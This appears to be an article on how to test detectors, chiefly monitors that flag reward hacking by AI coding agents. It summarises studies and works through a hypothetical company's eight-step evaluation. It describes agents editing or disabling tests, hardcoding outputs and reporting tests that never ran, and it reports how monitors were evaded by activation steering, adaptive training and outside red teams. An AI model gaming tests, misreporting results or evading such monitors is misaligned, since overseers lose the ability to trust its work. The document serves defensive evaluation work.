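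Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before any hacking had occurred. They had a separate language model write sample solutions to programming problems, in which the solver used an exploit, considered one but solved the problem honestly, or never thought of cheating. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that almost never hacked, and trained the monitor on its activations. The monitor resembles a probe, but at each point in the text it uses all the activations up to that point instead of only the current ones.

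They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Among 553 responses from this model, the monitor flagged every one that contained a hack and 14 that did not. Ten of those 14 included reasoning about exploits that did not lead to a hack in the final answer.

This is good evidence that success on planted cases can carry over to hacks that arise in training, though the conditions were favourable. The model's instructions described and prohibited three exploits, and the planted examples covered the same three, so the monitor was not tested on types of hack missing from the planted set. The model had also not been trained against the monitor, so these hacks were natural rather than adaptive.

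Ustaomeroglu and Qu also repeated the reinforcement learning with the monitor's scores in the reward. The policy lost reward for flagged words, and heavily flagged responses received no reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, even though they lasted twice as long as the original training. Models trained with the monitor also solved more new problems without hacking than the untrained model or models trained without a monitor.

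A simple linear probe trained on the same examples suppressed hacking about as well, so the new type of monitor does not explain the success. The study also differs from Wong and colleagues' in the model's size, instructions and written reasoning, and in the form of the penalty, and no experiment has separated these factors. The monitor's familiarity with the exploits probably matters. If the monitor catches nearly every hack and raises few false alarms, t − f is close to 1, and honest work earns more reward than hacking even for a policy that solves few problems. The policy then has little chance to learn that hacking is rewarded.

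### What old transcripts can test

After this training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed old labelled responses through the new models and scored them again. The monitor still detected nearly all the hacked ones. They also tried a more direct method, which used gradients to adjust the model's weights so that the monitor's score fell. After that training, the monitor no longer detected the same hacked responses.

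Replaying old responses is a good test for representation drift, because the text stays fixed and any change in score must come from the activations. It does not test for semantic evasion, because the old responses came from a model that had never trained against the monitor, so they contain none of the hacks a policy might have learned to evade it. To test for those, developers need new responses from the trained policy, labeled without relying on the monitor.

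Another of their experiments shows that a list of known exploits is not enough for that labelling. They used the monitor to adjust the hacking model's activations while it wrote, whenever the monitor's score was high. Fixed rules for recognising known exploits then flagged none of the 64 responses, down from 24. A language model that reviewed the same experiment for other kinds of cheating still found programs that returned expected test outputs without computing them, including one that passed its tests. The monitor's training examples had not included that type of hack, and the rules did not look for it.

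## How to test a detector so that the result carries over

A tester can guard against most of these failures in eight steps, from defining the manipulation to repeating the test when a new model comes out. Official guidance covers parts of this work in general terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released two drafts in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), introduces practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations, but they don't cover how to build a new test, interpret the results or attack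 the system, all of which a detector test requires.

NIST has also run a contest that shows how to test detectors in practice. Some teams submitted machine-written summaries of articles, and others submitted detectors to distinguish them from human-written summaries (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*).

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a company uses AI agents to fix bugs in its software and counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's tests. The company builds a monitor to read the agents' transcripts and flag those in which an agent cheated.

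### Step 1: Define the manipulation and the opponent

The tester first writes down what counts as manipulation, who or what produces it, and what information that source has about the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a statement, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack that succeeds only by going beyond the statement is a useful finding, but it does not refute the claim.

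Too narrow a definition of a hack can spoil every later step, as it did in some runs where Wong and colleagues screened hacks out of training. The company therefore defines a hack as anything an agent does, other than fixing the bug, to make a fix look successful, even if the agent also fixes the bug.

The company expects natural hacks from its own agents, which have never trained on the monitor's scores. It also expects adaptive hacks from these agents if it later trains them on the scores, and from outside contractors. It pays the contractors, who run their own agents, for each successful fix, and assumes they know the monitor's design and can see its scores.

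### Step 2: Plant cases of each type

The tester then plants cases of every type in the definition and reports recall for each. Many variants of one type can be mistaken for variety. Laugros and colleagues checked for this in their artificial image corruptions by measuring how robustness to one corruption correlated with robustness to another across 21 models. The average correlation was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. A tester with several detectors can make the same check. If the detectors that catch more of one type also catch more of another, the second type adds little to the test.

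The company has a language model insert 100 hacks of each of four types into honest transcripts from the same six software projects it used to develop the monitor.

| Type of hack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Edits the test files | 97 of 100 |
| Switches tests off | 94 of 100 |
| Writes the expected outputs into the program | 88 of 100 |
| Reports results of tests that never ran | 61 of 100 |

The pooled recall is 85%, but that figure depends on the equal numbers of each type, which the company chose for convenience.

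### Step 3: Hold out whole sources and planting tools

Developers often split their cases at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain any traces left by the tool that planted the errors. To avoid this, they can keep some sources and tools out of development entirely.

A detector's results can differ greatly even between similar sources. In the last round of the NIST contest, one detector had an AUROC of 0.997 on one set of machine-written summaries and 0.497 on another from the same team. Iyer and colleagues could see this because they scored each detector separately on each set.

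Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, review similar results for images and recommend judging a detector by its weakest relevant setting. They distinguish changes in the generator, the subject matter, and the way an image was captured. For example, the detector SAFE was about 96% accurate on three standard collections and 88% on images from 13 unfamiliar generators, but only 59% on unfamiliar subjects. A test that held out only generators would have missed most of this drop in accuracy.

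Testers need enough cases from each source to interpret the weakest result. If a detector's true recall is 80% on each of ten sources and the tester has 20 cases from each, the lowest of the ten measured recalls will typically be about 65% by chance alone.

The company uses a second language model to plant the same four types of hack in two projects that the monitor's developers never used. The monitor's recall is 76%, nine percentage points lower than before.

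### Step 4: Collect natural cases without relying on the detector

Finding natural cases with the detector itself inflates its recall. In October, the company's agents produce 20,000 transcripts. The monitor flags 300 of them, and reviewers confirm hacks in 120 of those. If the company looks no further, the monitor's recall appears to be 100%, because the only known hacks are the ones it flagged.

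To correct this, reviewers also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag:

estimated misses = hacks found in the sample × (unflagged transcripts ÷ transcripts read)

estimated recall = hacks caught ÷ (hacks caught + estimated misses)

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 19,700 unflagged transcripts and find three hacks. The estimated number of misses is 3 × 19.7, or about 59, so estimated recall is 120 ÷ 179, or 67%. But with only three hacks found, the 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 12 to 172, which puts recall between 41% and 91%. If they read 6,000 transcripts and find 18 hacks, the estimate is still 67%, but the interval for recall narrows to about 56% to 77%.

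The company could save effort by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, as long as it estimates the misses separately for each range of scores and then adds them up. It can't skip the lowest scores, because they would include any hack that the monitor rates as plainly innocent. If reviewers read 500 of the 18,000 lowest-scoring transcripts and found no hacks, the 18,000 could still contain more than 100.

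The reviewers should not know which transcripts the monitor flagged, since a flag may influence their judgement. Even a low rate of labelling errors matters when hacks are rare. If reviewers wrongly call one honest transcript in 1,000 a hack, 6,000 transcripts will produce about six false hacks, a third of the 18 in the example. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent hack. Reviewers also overlook some hacks, which makes recall look too high if the monitor misses the same ones.

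Sometimes a fixed rule can replace reviewers, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted similar temptations in text games. Nobody tells the models to cheat, and the label does not depend on a detector or a reader. On average, 12 models exploited a planted programming error in 35% of sessions but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4%, so a natural set built this way can still contain few examples of some types of cheating.

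### How many cases are enough

The usual approximation for the uncertainty in a recall figure r, measured on n independent cases, is

margin either way = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

HackBench has 41 natural cases. If a detector catches 70% of them, the margin of error is 14 points, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. The margin falls to 9 points with 100 cases and to 5 points with about 320. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, which is why precise figures for natural hacks are rare.

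The approximation fails when the detector misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 30 cases is (1 − m)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so a perfect result on 30 cases still allows a miss rate near 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The same rule applies to false alarms, so a tester needs about 3,000 innocent cases without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

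Related cases carry less information than independent ones. Suppose 100 hacks come from ten projects, ten from each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The set is then only as informative as about 36 independent cases (100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Statistical models such as generalised linear mixed models can account for this grouping. NIST's AI 800-3, from February 2026, applied them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

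### Step 5: Set the threshold on innocent cases and edit those too

The tester should choose the threshold using only innocent cases, before scoring any manipulated ones, and then leave it unchanged. Shill and Nandi point out that the original tests on DetectRL used a new threshold for each kind of edit, so they could not show a rise in false alarms.

The company sets its threshold to flag 1% of 2,000 September transcripts that reviewers had confirmed as honest. Nearly 1% of unreviewed transcripts would contain hacks, which would take up many of the highest scores and push the threshold too high. Only 20 of the confirmed transcripts lie above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. To include this uncertainty in their results, Shill and Nandi resampled their data 1,000 times and set a new threshold each time. In October the company's monitor flags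 180 of about 19,800 honest transcripts, or 0.9%, close to the target.

The innocent cases also need the same edits as the manipulated ones, as in two-sided tests of AI-text detectors. Reese and colleagues report a similar precaution with probes for backdoored language models. When the innocent prompts contained no part of the trigger, even probes on the model's unprocessed input did quite well, probably by detecting the trigger itself. When the innocent prompts ended with the trigger's last word, those probes did no better than chance. Probes deeper in the model did about equally well in both tests, which is good evidence that they detected more than that word.

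For its own check, the company has the second planting model insert harmless commands into honest transcripts. The monitor flags 6% of these, compared with about 1% of unedited ones, so it partly responds to traces of the planting. At a stricter threshold that flags 1% of the edited honest transcripts, recall on the hacks from step 3 falls from 76% to 70%.

### Step 6: Give an independent team a stated budget

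People who did not build the detector should try to evade it, with stated limits on time, attempts and feedback. Many developers instead run a standard set of old attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows how misleading that can be when testing whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in its data, and the same problem arises with detectors. The best existing attack on one agent succeeded 11% of the time. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for that agent using one set of tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

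The number of attempts also changes the result. In the same study, attacks on five tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 would be almost certain, so attacks on some tasks must have kept failing. Testers should measure repeated attempts directly because they can't calculate the result from the average single-attempt rate. The number of attempts also varies widely between tests. CAISI also analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Surviving a few hundred attempts is a much weaker result than surviving thousands.

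A test's independence depends partly on having different people build the detector and produce the text it is tested on. Iyer and colleagues excluded every pairing of a detector and a text generator built by the same team. NIST's 2026 text challenge adds a separate role for people who write prompts designed to produce misleading but believable text.

The tester then plots how often attacks evade the detector against how much of their effect they keep, since an opponent may have to give up the effect to evade detection. The company gives an outside team two weeks and 5,000 scored queries. The team practises on one set of tasks and reports its results on 50 others, each of which starts with ten failing tests.

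| Failing tests that the hack must make pass | Tasks where a hack evades the monitor |
|---|---|
| All ten | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| At least seven | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| At least three | 46 of 50 (92%) |

Contractors are paid only if every test passes, so the first row matters most. The other rows would matter more if the opponent benefited from partial success.

### Step 7: Train a model against the detector, several times

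If the detector's score will influence training, the tester needs a closed-loop test, in which a policy trains with that score in its reward. The influence can be indirect, as when a developer uses the detector to filter training data or choose between versions of a model.

Training only once or twice is a common mistake. Runs with identical settings but different seeds can end differently, as they did for Wong and colleagues. If none of three runs ends in hacking, the true share of runs that end that way could still be as high as 63%. If none of ten does, the limit is 26%.

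The tester also needs runs without the monitor to confirm that the task leads to hacking. Afterwards, people or fixed rules, not the monitor, should label new answers from the trained policy.

The company trains a small model ten times without the monitor and ten times with a penalty for flagged answers. All ten runs without the monitor end in hacking, as do four of the ten with the penalty. In those four runs, reviewers find that the monitor catches only 20% of the hacks. The company decides not to use the monitor in training.

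### Step 8: Repeat the test

A result can stop being valid when the agents' model, the monitor, its threshold or the type of work changes. If the test is repeated with entirely new cases, it is hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from the detector or the cases. Detectors in the NIST contest generally improved over three rounds, but each round used a different test set, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases. Running the old detector on the new cases, and the new detector on the old ones, would separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the cases.

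Checking a few natural cases every week won't quickly show that the monitor is getting worse. At the October rate, a weekly sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would contain a missed hack about once every three weeks, so the company could take months to notice if the rate doubled. Planted cases are better for frequent checks because the company can run hundreds of them in an hour and see at once if, for example, a new transcript format has broken the monitor. But planted cases would not show that a new agent had begun to hack in an unfamiliar way. The company therefore runs its planted cases weekly, and samples unflagged transcripts again every quarter and whenever it changes the agents' model. The outside team returns once a year, or sooner if the monitor changes.

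### The claim that the results permit

The company can now write a claim that states the conditions along with the figures:

> In October 2026, the monitor caught about 67% of our agents' hacks (95% interval 56% to 77%) and flagged 0.9% of honest transcripts. About 40% of its flags were correct. An outside team with two weeks and 5,000 scored queries got fully effective hacks past it on 31 of 50 tasks. In four of ten training runs, a policy penalised by the monitor still learned to hack. These results do not cover other agents, other kinds of work or later models.

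With these results, the company can reasonably use the monitor to choose transcripts for human review, but not to approve contractors' work or to penalise a model in training. If the company had stopped after step 2, it might have announced that the monitor catches 85% of hacks. NIST similarly warns that the scores in its public rankings of TrojAI's backdoor detectors measure performance on one dataset, not a detector's general quality.

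### Costs and secret test sets

Most of the company's work is in step 4. Reading 6,300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 1,050 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. In other fields, making the cases takes more work. TrojAI's organisers trained 19,264 models for their tests, about half of them with backdoors. One image round had 1,584 models, but the first round with large language models had only 24, of which 12 were for testing, so its results are much less precise.

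A tester can save money by doing the cheap steps first and stopping if a result rules out the intended use. If the monitor had caught only 20% of the hacks from the second planting model, the company would have had little reason to pay for an outside team. A university that buys an AI-text detector could leave steps 2, 3 and 6 to the vendor or an independent laboratory and focus on innocent essays by its own students, which nobody else can supply.

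Keeping test cases secret stops developers from fitting a detector to them, as it did in TrojAI. TrojAI's organisers ran detectors on machines without network access and limited how often each team could submit. NIST (2026) has since launched a general programme that tests volunteers' AI models on unseen data in a sealed environment. Commercial detectors are harder to test this way if they run only on the vendor's computers, because the tester has to send the vendor the secret cases.

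Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Shill and Nandi discovered that two ready-made portions of DetectRL labelled 33% of the human text as machine-written. They could do this only because the data were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definitions, the planting method, the number of cases of each type and a sample of them, and to release the remaining cases once a new set replaces them. The team in step 6 should know the detector's design even if the test cases stay secret.

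### When planted cases are enough

Planted cases can be enough when they are identical to the cases the detector will be used on. For example, a filter for invisible characters checks text against a fixed list, so it works the same way whether a script or a person inserted them. A scan for exact copies of a known malicious file is similar. Testers still need ordinary innocent cases to measure false alarms.

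Planted cases are also enough to check that an update has not broken a detector, or to reject a detector that fails on obvious cases. Failure on planted cases is weaker evidence against a detector if they may be harder than natural ones, as some hand-planted software errors seemed to be. Choosing between detectors with planted cases needs more care. Planted cases worked well for comparing software test suites, but the ranking of fact-checkers changed when researchers moved from scripted errors to real summaries.

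Testers may have no natural backdoors to collect. Planted backdoors are then the best evidence available, and any claim about the detector should name the planting methods tested.
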